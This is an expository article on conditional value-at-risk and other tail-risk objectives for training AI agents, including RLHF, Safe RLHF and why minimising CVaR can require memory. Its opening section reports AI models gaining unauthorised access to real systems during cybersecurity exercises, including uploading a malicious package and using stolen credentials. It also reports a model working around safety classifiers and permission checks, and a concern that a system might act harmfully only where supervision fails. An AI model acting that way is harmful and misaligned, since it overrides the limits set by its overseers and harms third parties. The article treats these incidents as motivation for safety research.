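# Training against rare harmful behaviour with tail-risk objectives: conditional value-at-risk, randomisation and memory

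## Rare harmful behaviour and how trained agents are modelled

A tail-risk objective is a training goal under which developers judge an artificial agent by its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a robot controller or a language model that writes text and runs commands. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to raise the average score. An agent can have a high average score and still cause severe harm in a small fraction of cases. The most studied tail-risk objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, where developers choose what fraction of all outcomes to include.

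### Small failure rates at large scale

If a language model fails once in a million queries and answers a billion of them, it fails about a thousand times. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, start from this arithmetic: with billions of queries, even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. Testing happens at a much smaller scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. Write $p_i$ for the probability that query $i$ produces the harmful behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is then

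$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If every $p_i$ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one failure. The chance rises to 63% with a million queries and to more than 99.99% with ten million.

Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the harmful behaviour. An overall rate of one in a million may mean that every query carries a tiny risk, or that one query in a million elicits the behaviour nearly every time.

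Some incidents that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed look more like the latter. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In one of the six, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

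In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a seventh run and reported that a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts had found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because a great many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. When Anthropic recreated the triggering situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour seems to have been rare mainly because the situation was rare. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which the models believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they acted recklessly, which makes their training part of the problem.

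Milder cases occur in ordinary work. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100,000 cases in a billion completions.

A system may also deliberately keep its harmful behaviour rare. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the worry that a system intending to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Ordinary sampling, in tests or in training, would probably miss this behaviour.

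### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from scores is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a number for each step, which is either a reward (higher is better) or a cost (lower is better). "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

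For example, a maintenance agent might clear old files off a server in two jobs, one after the other. The states are "first job waiting", "second job waiting" and "finished". On each job the agent can delete the files at once, for a reward of 3, or check with their owner first, for a reward of 2 because checking takes time. Deleting at once has a 1% chance of destroying a file that somebody needed, which has a cost of 10, while checking first carries no such risk. An episode is one run through both jobs, and the agent's rewards and costs are each summed over the episode.

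A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. "Delete at once on the first job, check on the second" is a memoryless policy, since it depends only on the current state. "On the second job, check only if the first one destroyed a file, and otherwise delete at once" is history-dependent, because two episodes can reach the same state, "second job waiting", and continue differently. Both rules are deterministic, whereas a randomised policy leaves some choices to chance, for instance by tossing a coin at each job.

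Whether a rule uses memory depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the state also recorded the cost so far, the rule about checking after a loss would be memoryless.

Suppose the developer wants the highest average of reward minus cost. Deleting at once is worth 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 on average and checking is worth 2, so the agent should delete at once both times. Remembering the first job would not help, because its result adds the same amount to the total whichever action comes next. Tossing a coin would not help either, because mixing a better action with a worse one lowers the average. The same reasoning, worked backwards from the last step, shows that every finite MDP with a fixed number of steps has a memoryless deterministic policy that achieves the highest average, provided that the state includes the step number.

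An average can also hide how a policy randomises. One version of the maintenance agent could toss a coin at each job to decide between deleting at once and checking. Another could toss a single coin at the start and apply the result to both jobs, which is per-episode randomisation. Both versions have an average cost of 0.1 per episode, but the chance of destroying files on both jobs is 1 in 40,000 with two tosses and 1 in 20,000 with one. Anyone who cares about the worst episodes therefore has a reason to prefer two tosses.

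### Fine-tuning from human feedback

For language models, the score is usually based on people's judgements, which *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns into a reward. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats RLHF as a standard approach. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

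Developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of the kind of text they want. The result also serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which they measure later changes. They then have the model write two responses to the same prompt $x$ and ask people which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a second network that gives a response $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The fit assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

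$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change this probability, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model, now a policy $\pi$, generates responses, and an algorithm adjusts it to maximise

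$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and responses, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over text that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues note that without the penalty, training can exploit errors in the reward model and end in degenerate or repetitive text.

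Both terms are averages, so a response that scores −100 but that the model writes only once in a million times lowers the expected reward by 0.0001. Almost any gain in everyday helpfulness will outweigh that.

Text generation fits the MDP model directly. The state is the prompt together with the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward model gives a single score once the response is complete, and every earlier step has a reward of zero. In practice, developers often apply the drift penalty at each token, so the algorithm receives some signal before the response is complete.

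If the maintenance agent were a language model, its prompt would list the files and its actions would be the tokens of a command. Its policy would be formally memoryless, but it could still use all the earlier text, because the state is the whole text so far. The policy would also be randomised whenever the model samples its tokens. Within a single response, the only sources of chance are which prompt arrives and this sampling. Once the agent runs its command on a real server, the server's reply is another source of chance.

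### Limits on average cost

One established way to build safety into this model is to track cost separately from reward. In a constrained MDP, the goal is to maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit. Suppose the limit for the maintenance agent is an average cost of 0.1 per episode. Deleting immediately on both jobs costs 0.2 on average, which exceeds the limit. Deleting immediately on one job and checking on the other costs exactly 0.1 and earns a reward of 5, so it is allowed. But an agent following this policy still destroys a file in one episode out of a hundred, and the cost in that episode is a hundred times the limit.

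*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the expected-cost constraint to language models. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings were used to train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model $C(x,y)$, in which zero is meaningful because the safety labels push the scores of harmful responses above it and those of harmless responses below it.

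Their first formulation required $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response that the model might give. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the expected cost, plus an adjustable margin. The algorithm adds the cost to the objective with a weight that rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Three rounds of this training, starting from the model Alpaca-7B, cut the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The researchers had designed many of those prompts to provoke harm, so 2.45% is not an estimate for everyday use.

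The weakness is in the step from every response to the average. Chaudhary and colleagues object that good scores can offset bad ones, and it takes only invented numbers to see how far this can go. Here are two policies, with the scores of 1,000 responses from each:

| Policy | Cost scores of 1,000 responses | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
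| B | 950 at −3, 50 at +9 | −2.4 | +9 |

Policy A never gives a harmful response and policy B gives fifty, but their average costs are the same, and both are well below the limit of zero. With these scores, B could give harmful responses a quarter of the time before it reached the limit. If training then lowered the score of its harmless responses from −3 to −4, the permitted share of harmful responses would rise to about 31%, even though the lower score makes nobody safer.

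The obvious fix is to tighten the limit, which is the purpose of the margin in Safe RLHF. This works, but crudely. At a limit of −2.9, a version of policy B with eight harmful responses in a thousand passes, while policy A, which has none, fails. Another fix is to count every negative score as zero, so that harmless responses can't offset harmful ones. But this still treats a score of 1 on every tenth response the same as a score of 1,000 on one response in ten thousand, because both average 0.1.

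Much of the later work on Safe RLHF has strengthened other parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the lack of a formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the constraint from single episodes of fixed length to continuing interactions with a user. Both methods still constrain an average, and in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that a constraint on expected cost guarantees nothing about the tail.

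An objective built on the worst 5% of responses would immediately separate policies A and B. But an algorithm may not be able to optimise such an objective in practice, because most of what the agent does in training falls outside that 5%. The objective may also change what kind of policy is needed. The maintenance agent did not need to randomise or remember, but the argument for that relied on averaging over all episodes. It may fail when only the worst episodes matter, so a tail objective might require agents that do both.

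## What conditional value-at-risk measures

Let $C$ be the cost of one episode, or of one response from a language model, where a higher cost means greater harm. $C$ is random because the agent's circumstances, its choices and the results of its actions all vary. The risk level $\alpha$ is the fraction of all outcomes, counted from the worst, that the developer wants to average, such as 0.05 for the worst 5%.

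### The edge of the tail and the average beyond it

The value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at the edge of that worst fraction:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

In words, it is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. CVaR is the average cost beyond that edge. If cost varies continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability, then

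$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha(C)].$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used this definition to choose portfolios of financial instruments. Finance writers usually state the confidence level $1-\alpha$ instead, so their "95% CVaR" is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

The simple definition fails when many outcomes share the threshold value. This is common with harm, because most episodes may cost exactly zero and the rest may fall into a few grades of severity. Suppose that under policy M an episode costs 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.07 and 100 with probability 0.03. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the VaR is 10, since 3% of episodes cost more than 10 but 10% cost more than any lower threshold from 0 upwards. The average over all episodes that cost 10 or more is 37, but those are 10% of episodes,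 twice as many as intended. The average over episodes that cost more than 10 is 100, but those are only 3%. The worst 5% consists of every episode at 100, plus enough of the episodes at 10 to make up the other 2%:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 10}{0.05} = 64.$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, made this the general definition, and described it as splitting the "atom" of probability at the threshold. With $v$ for the VaR, and $\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}$ equal to 1 when the cost exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise,

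$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}\big] + \big(\alpha - P(C>v)\big)\,v\Big).$$

Leaving out the correction can give absurd results. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives an example using payoffs, where the lowest outcomes are the worst. Half of the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half equal 2, so the overall average is 1.25. An uncorrected formula for the average of the worst three quarters includes all of the outcomes at 2 but divides by only 0.75. The result is 1.67, which would make the worst outcomes better than the overall average. The corrected value is 1.

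The correction also removes jumps. For policy M, the average over all episodes that cost at least the VaR is 37 for every $\alpha$ from 0.03 to just under 0.10, then jumps to 100 when $\alpha$ drops below 0.03. The exact CVaR rises continuously from 37 to 100 as $\alpha$ falls from 0.10 to 0.03.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

The definition above requires the VaR before the CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that gives both at once:

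$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \left\{ b + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+]}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

Here $b$ is a trial threshold, and $(C-b)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it does not. For policy M at $\alpha = 0.05$, a few trial values give:

| Threshold b | Expected excess over b | Excess divided by 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 74 | 74 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 64 | 69 |
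| 10 | 2.7 | 54 | 64 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 30 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The minimum is 64, the CVaR found by hand, and it occurs at $b = 10$, the VaR.

To see why, raise $b$ by a small amount $\delta$. The first term grows by $\delta$. The excess shrinks by $\delta$ in every episode that costs more than $b$, so the second term falls by $\delta P(C>b)/\alpha$. The total therefore changes by

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{P(C>b)}{\alpha}\right).$$

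Raising $b$ lowers the total while more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have costs above $b$, and increases it once fewer than $\alpha$ do. The VaR is the value of $b$ at which the total stops falling. For policy M, the slope is −1 between 0 and 10, where 10% of episodes have costs above $b$, and +0.4 between 10 and 100, where 3% do. If exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have costs above $b$ over a range of values, the total is flat over that range and the VaR is its left end.

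The minimum is the CVaR, because substituting $b = v$ into the formula gives the exact definition, including the split atom. This follows from $\mathbb{E}[(C-v)^+] = \mathbb{E}[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}] - v\,P(C>v)$.

The formula is useful in training because a developer can search for the policy and the threshold together. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint search ends at the same minimum as minimising CVaR directly. For any fixed $b$, the only part that depends on the policy is an ordinary expectation, the expected excess over $b$. An algorithm can estimate it from $n$ sampled episodes with costs $C_1, \dots, C_n$:

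$$b + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - b)^+.$$

In their portfolio problems this expression was also convex, so any local minimum was a global one, and they could solve the sampled version by linear programming. For a neural network, a local minimum may not be global, because the expected excess need not be a convex function of the network's weights.

### An adversary who changes the probabilities

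CVaR has a second exact description, in which nobody has to find a threshold. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a worst-case analysis of expected costs under altered probabilities:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}[Q\,C] \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le Q \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ and } \mathbb{E}[Q] = 1.$$

$Q$ is a multiplier that an imagined adversary applies to the probability of each outcome. The adversary can choose any multiplier from 0 to $1/\alpha$ for each outcome, provided that the new probabilities add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the largest multiplier is 20. Against policy M, the adversary raises the probability of cost 100 from 0.03 to 0.60, gives the remaining 0.40 to cost 10 and leaves nothing for cost 0. The expected cost is then 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 10 = 64 again.

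A developer who does not trust the test distribution can use CVaR to bound the average cost in deployment. If no outcome is more than 20 times as frequent in deployment as in testing, that average cannot exceed the 5% CVaR from the tests.

A factor of 20 may be far too small. The rates of harm in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises and in its simulation of the triggering situation differ by a factor of nearly 19,000, although they measure somewhat different behaviour. Covering a shift that large would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005. No $\alpha$ covers an outcome with zero probability under the test distribution, because any multiple of zero is zero.

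### Coherence

In the 1990s Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed conditions that a reasonable measure of risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. Rockafellar restates the conditions for costs. Apart from a technical condition about limits, a coherent measure $R$ has these properties:

- If the cost is certain to be $c$, then $R = c$.
- If one policy costs no more than another in every circumstance, its $R$ is no higher (monotonicity).
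- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies $R$ by the same number.
- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, $R(C_1 + C_2) \le R(C_1) + R(C_2)$ (subadditivity).

CVaR meets all of these conditions, but VaR fails the last, subadditivity, which requires the risk of a combination to be at most the sum of the risks of its parts. Suppose that an agent does two independent jobs, each with a 3% chance of a cost of 100. At $\alpha = 0.05$ each job has a VaR of zero, because 3% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one job incurs the cost is 5.91%, so the VaR of the two together is 100. Each job would pass a test that requires a VaR of zero, but the combination would fail it. The CVaR is 60 for each job and 101.8 for both together, which is below the sum of 120. Adding the CVaRs from separate audits of the parts therefore gives an upper bound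 on the CVaR of the whole.

A common alternative, the average plus some number of standard deviations, fails monotonicity because it can rise when no episode has become worse. If a policy has a loss of exactly 10 in every episode, its average plus one standard deviation is 10. If one episode in a hundred instead has a loss of 0, the average falls to 9.9 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 1, so the measure rises to about 10.9.

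Coherence also depends on splitting the atom at the threshold. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that the two uncorrected tail averages, which gave 37 and 100 for policy M, are not coherent when outcomes share the threshold value. Subadditivity applies to sums of costs and does not cover choosing between two policies by coin toss. Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that CVaR does not behave linearly under that kind of randomisation.

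### Comparison with other criteria

Let policy N cost nothing in 99% of episodes and 350 in the other 1%. It has fewer harmful episodes than policy M, but they are worse:

| Criterion | Policy M | Policy N | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 3.7 | 3.5 | N |
| Probability of a cost above 50 | 3% | 1% | N |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 10 | 0 | N |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 64 | 70 | M |
| Worst case | 100 | 350 | M |

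A limit on expected cost would slightly favour N. Rockafellar accepts averages where ups and downs can cancel out over a long run, but calls them "generally ridiculous" as a safety constraint, because nobody would be satisfied with a building that is safe on average.

A chance constraint limits the probability that cost exceeds some threshold $z$. This is equivalent to limiting VaR, since $P(C > z) \le \alpha$ exactly when $\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le z$. N looks much better than M on both measures, and would look just as good if its bad episodes cost 350 million. A CVaR limit at the same $\alpha$ and $z$ is stricter, because CVaR is never below VaR.

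The worst case has the opposite defect, because it doesn't depend on how likely an outcome is. N would remain worse than M even if N's cost of 350 occurred only once in a billion episodes. Rockafellar adds that requiring safety in every conceivable storm or earthquake may leave no acceptable design. Similarly, a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the worst case over all possible responses is much the same before and after training.

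First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions. One policy dominates another if its probability of a cost above $z$ is no higher for every threshold $z$, and lower for at least one. Neither M nor N dominates the other, because N has the smaller probability at every threshold from 0 to just under 100, and M has the smaller probability from 100 to just under 350. If M's cost of 100 fell to 80, the new policy would dominate the old one. Expected cost, VaR and CVaR never rank a dominated policy above the one that dominates it. Comparing policies by dominance doesn't require choosing $\alpha$, but it often leaves two policies unranked.

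CVaR always gives a ranking, but the ranking can depend on $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ between 0.03 and 0.10, the CVaR of M is $(2.7 + 10\alpha)/\alpha$ and that of N is $3.5/\alpha$. The two are equal at $\alpha = 0.08$, so a developer who averages the worst 10% should choose N, while one who averages the worst 5% should choose M. The right fraction cannot be derived mathematically.

CVaR is also harder to estimate than VaR. A test of 1,000 episodes under policy N would produce ten bad ones on average, but seven or thirteen would be unsurprising. The estimated CVaR would then be 49 or 91, one below and one above M's 64, while the estimated VaR would be zero in both cases. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) describe simulations in which CVaR estimates were less stable than VaR estimates at the same level,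 especially when extreme losses were relatively common. They consider this comparison unfair because the two measures describe different parts of the distribution at the same level. In one of their credit-risk examples, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ equalled VaR at $\alpha = 0.01$, and they think comparing the measures at levels matched this way would be fairer. But they accept that CVaR can mislead without a good model of the tail.

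The choice of criterion matters much more when costs are usually zero and occasionally enormous than when they are normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that when losses are normally distributed and the best portfolios only just meet the required return, the same portfolio minimises variance, VaR and CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR of a normal distribution is its average plus 2.06 standard deviations, so among policies with the same average it depends only on the standard deviation.

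### When CVaR reduces to expected cost

CVaR does not improve on expected cost for every kind of rare harm. Suppose that harm is simply yes or no, so that $C$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ consists entirely of harmful episodes and its average is 1. If $p$ is smaller, the worst fraction contains all the harmful episodes, and zeros fill the rest. Hence

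$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

A limit $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, with $d$ below 1, therefore holds exactly when $p \le \alpha d$. Since $p$ is also the expected cost, the tail constraint is equivalent to limiting expected cost to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $d = 0.2$, for example, harm can occur in at most 1% of episodes.

CVaR is a worse training objective than expected cost in this case. Cutting the rate of harm from 50% to 10% leaves the 5% CVaR at 1, so training would get no signal from a large improvement.

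Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, say that CVaR can be unintuitive when failure is binary, and they prefer a chance constraint in that case. But with a yes-or-no cost, a chance constraint is another limit on $p$. They note that a chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint if each episode scores 1 when it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. They avoid this approach because the signal is sparse and the agent must fail before it can learn from it.

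Grading the harm by severity does not by itself rescue CVaR. Suppose that costs are never negative and that the probability of a non-zero cost is at most $\alpha$. The VaR is then zero, and setting $b = 0$ in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

Among policies that meet these conditions, the one with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest CVaR, however unequal the harms may be. If non-zero costs occur with probability greater than $\alpha$, setting $b = 0$ still gives an upper limit on CVaR, because the formula takes the minimum over all $b$. So when costs are non-negative, keeping expected cost below $\alpha d$ also keeps CVaR below $d$.

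A cost of 1 with probability 0.01 has the same expected value, 0.01, as a cost of 100 with probability 0.0001.

| Risk level α | CVaR, cost 1 at probability 0.01 | CVaR, cost 100 at probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 |

The two have the same conditional value-at-risk when $\alpha$ is 0.01, the probability of the milder harm, or higher. Below that level they differ, and at $\alpha = 0.0001$ they differ by a factor of 100.

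The maintenance agent's choice between one coin toss for both jobs and a separate toss for each is similar. Either way, the expected cost is 0.1 and the agent loses at least one file in just under 1% of episodes. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is therefore 2 for both, which gives the developer no reason to prefer separate tosses. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the CVaR is 15 with one toss and 12.5 with two.

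CVaR at an ordinary level such as 5% adds information beyond the expected cost when more than 5% of episodes have a non-zero cost. Policy M is an example, because it causes some kind of harm in 10% of episodes. Another is a robot that uses energy or wears down its parts in every episode, because its cost varies even when nothing goes wrong.

The scores of a learned cost model also vary across ordinary outputs. Safe RLHF allows negative scores, so the reduction to expected cost does not apply, but harmless responses can then make up most of the tail. Suppose the cost model gives harmless responses a score of −3 and harmful ones +9, and one response in a thousand is harmful. Harmless responses make up 98% of the worst 5%, and the CVaR is −2.76. Eliminating every harmful response would lower the CVaR to −3. Lowering the harmless scores to −3.25 would reduce it slightly more, to −3.005, even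 if every harmful response remained.

The same offsetting that weakened the limit on average cost now happens inside the tail. Counting negative scores as zero would stop it, but positive costs would then be rarer than $\alpha$ and all other costs would be zero, so CVaR would again be expected cost divided by $\alpha$. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to set $\alpha$ no higher than the rate of harm, here one in a thousand, and below that rate if the harmful responses differ in severity.

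## Why minimising a tail average can require memory

The agent needs neither memory nor randomisation when non-zero costs are rare enough for CVaR to reduce to expected cost. If such costs are more common, the best action may depend on what has already happened in the episode.

### Gambling only after a loss

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first costs 0 or 10 with equal chance, whatever the agent does, and both outcomes lead to the same state. The agent then chooses "safe", which costs 4, or "gamble", which costs nothing with probability 0.8 and 15 with probability 0.2. The developer wants the lowest CVaR of the total cost at $\alpha = 0.5$, which is the average of the worst half of episodes. There are four deterministic policies:

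| After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 10 | Total costs | Average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 4 (50%), 14 (50%) | 9 | 14 |
| gamble | gamble | 0 (40%), 10 (40%), 15 (10%), 25 (10%) | 8 | 14 |
| safe | gamble | 4 (50%), 10 (40%), 25 (10%) | 8.5 | 13 |
| gamble | safe | 0 (40%), 14 (50%), 15 (10%) | 8.5 | 14.2 |

A memoryless agent cannot tell the two first costs apart, so it has only the first two policies, and both give 14. Tossing a coin between them doesn't help. If the agent gambles with probability $q$ whatever the first cost was, the worst half of episodes consists of $0.1q$ at 25, $0.1q$ at 15, $0.5(1-q)$ at 14 and $0.3q$ at 10. The CVaR is

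$$\frac{2.5q + 1.5q + 7(1-q) + 3q}{0.5} = 14$$

for every $q$. An agent that remembers the first cost can gamble only after the 10, which brings the CVaR down to 13.

Under that policy, the episodes that began with a 10 are exactly the worst half, so only their average cost matters. For them, gambling is better because it costs 3 on average, against 4 for safe. The episodes that began with a 0 stay out of the worst half as long as their total cost is below 14, but gambling would raise one in five of them to 15. Switching from safe to gamble only after a 10 therefore lowers the CVaR from 14 to 13, while switching only after a 0 raises it to 14.2, although the agent is in the same state both times.

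This breaks dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP. Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backwards. It finds the best action in each state, records the expected cost from there on, and uses those numbers to choose actions one step earlier. This works for averages because earlier costs don't affect which later action is best. For CVaR, the second state in the example has no single best action, so there is no single number to pass back.

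Memory helps in this example only when $\alpha$ is between 0.375 and 0.875. Below that range the best policy is to play safe every time, and above it the best policy is to gamble every time.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose the first cost was 10, and the developer recalculates the CVaR of the remaining cost, again at $\alpha = 0.5$. Safe has a CVaR of 4, and the gamble has a CVaR of $(0.2 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 0)/0.5 = 6$, the average of the worst half of its outcomes. Safe is therefore better by this calculation, but the plan that was best at the start requires the gamble. An agent that recalculated at every step would always choose safe and get a CVaR of 14 instead of 13 for the total cost.

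This is called time inconsistency. A plan can be optimal at the start and stop being optimal later by the same criterion, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Both calculations are correct, but the first averages over the worst half of all episodes, while the second averages over the worst half of those that began with a 10, which is only a quarter of all episodes.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, point out that time consistency has several meanings. Under a definition they take from Alexander Shapiro, the best action must not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen. The best policy in the example also violates this definition. If the first cost is 10 or 20 instead of 0 or 10, every total rises by 10, so the best policy is to gamble after a 20 and play safe after a 10. After a cost of 10, the agent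 should therefore gamble if the alternative was 0 and play safe if the alternative was 20, even though neither alternative can still occur.

### Carrying the unused threshold

Bäuerle and Ott showed how to recover dynamic programming by adding one number to the state. They started from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is a minimum over a threshold $b$. The order of two minimisations never matters, so the search for a policy $\pi$ can go inside the search for $b$:

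$$\min_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \left\{ b + \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)^+\big] \right\}.$$

For a fixed $b$, the inner problem is to minimise the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds $b$. The agent needs to know how much of the threshold is left, so let $s$ start at $b$ and fall by $c$ whenever the agent incurs a cost $c$. The augmented state is the ordinary state together with $s$. In the augmented problem, the only cost comes at the end of the episode and is the amount by which $s$ has fallen below zero. This problem is an ordinary MDP, and dynamic programming solves it.

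Bäuerle and Ott proved that the best policy on the augmented state does at least as well on the inner problem as any policy that uses the complete history. Twenty steps with two possible outcomes each produce about a million histories, but the agent needs to remember only one number, $s$. If all the cost falls on the last step, the agent does not need to remember $s$ either, because it stays at $b$ until then.

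In the safe/gamble example, an agent with $s$ left at the second step expects an excess of $(4-s)^+$ from safe and $0.8(-s)^+ + 0.2(15-s)^+$ from the gamble. The gamble is better whenever $s$ is below 1.25. Trying several values of $b$ gives:

| Threshold b | After 0 | After 10 | Expected excess | b plus excess divided by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gamble | gamble | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | safe | gamble | 6.5 | 15 |
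| 4 | safe | gamble | 4.5 | 13 |
| 10 | safe | gamble | 1.5 | 13 |
| 12 | safe | safe | 1 | 14 |
| 14 | safe | safe | 0 | 14 |

The minimum is 13, attained for any $b$ from 4 to 10 by the policy that gambles only after a loss. The time inconsistency is also gone. With $b = 10$ and a first cost of 10, the agent has $s = 0$ left, and gambling is still the better choice by its original criterion. The inconsistency arises only if somebody resets $\alpha$ to 0.5 halfway.

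The outer search can be difficult. Bäuerle and Ott note that each trial value of $b$ requires solving an MDP and that the function to minimise is generally not convex. In the example, the function is flat at 14 for every $b$ between 11.25 and 14, so a local search starting at 12 would find no improvement in either direction and settle on always playing safe. The function's slope is never steeper than $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$, so a fine enough grid of values will come close to the minimum. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this bound is 21, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine.

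Randomisation is unnecessary here. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the reason: for a fixed threshold, the objective is linear in the action probabilities. Let $W(a)$ be the expected excess if the agent takes action $a$ in some augmented state and acts optimally afterwards. If it chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the expected excess is

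$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,W(a).$$

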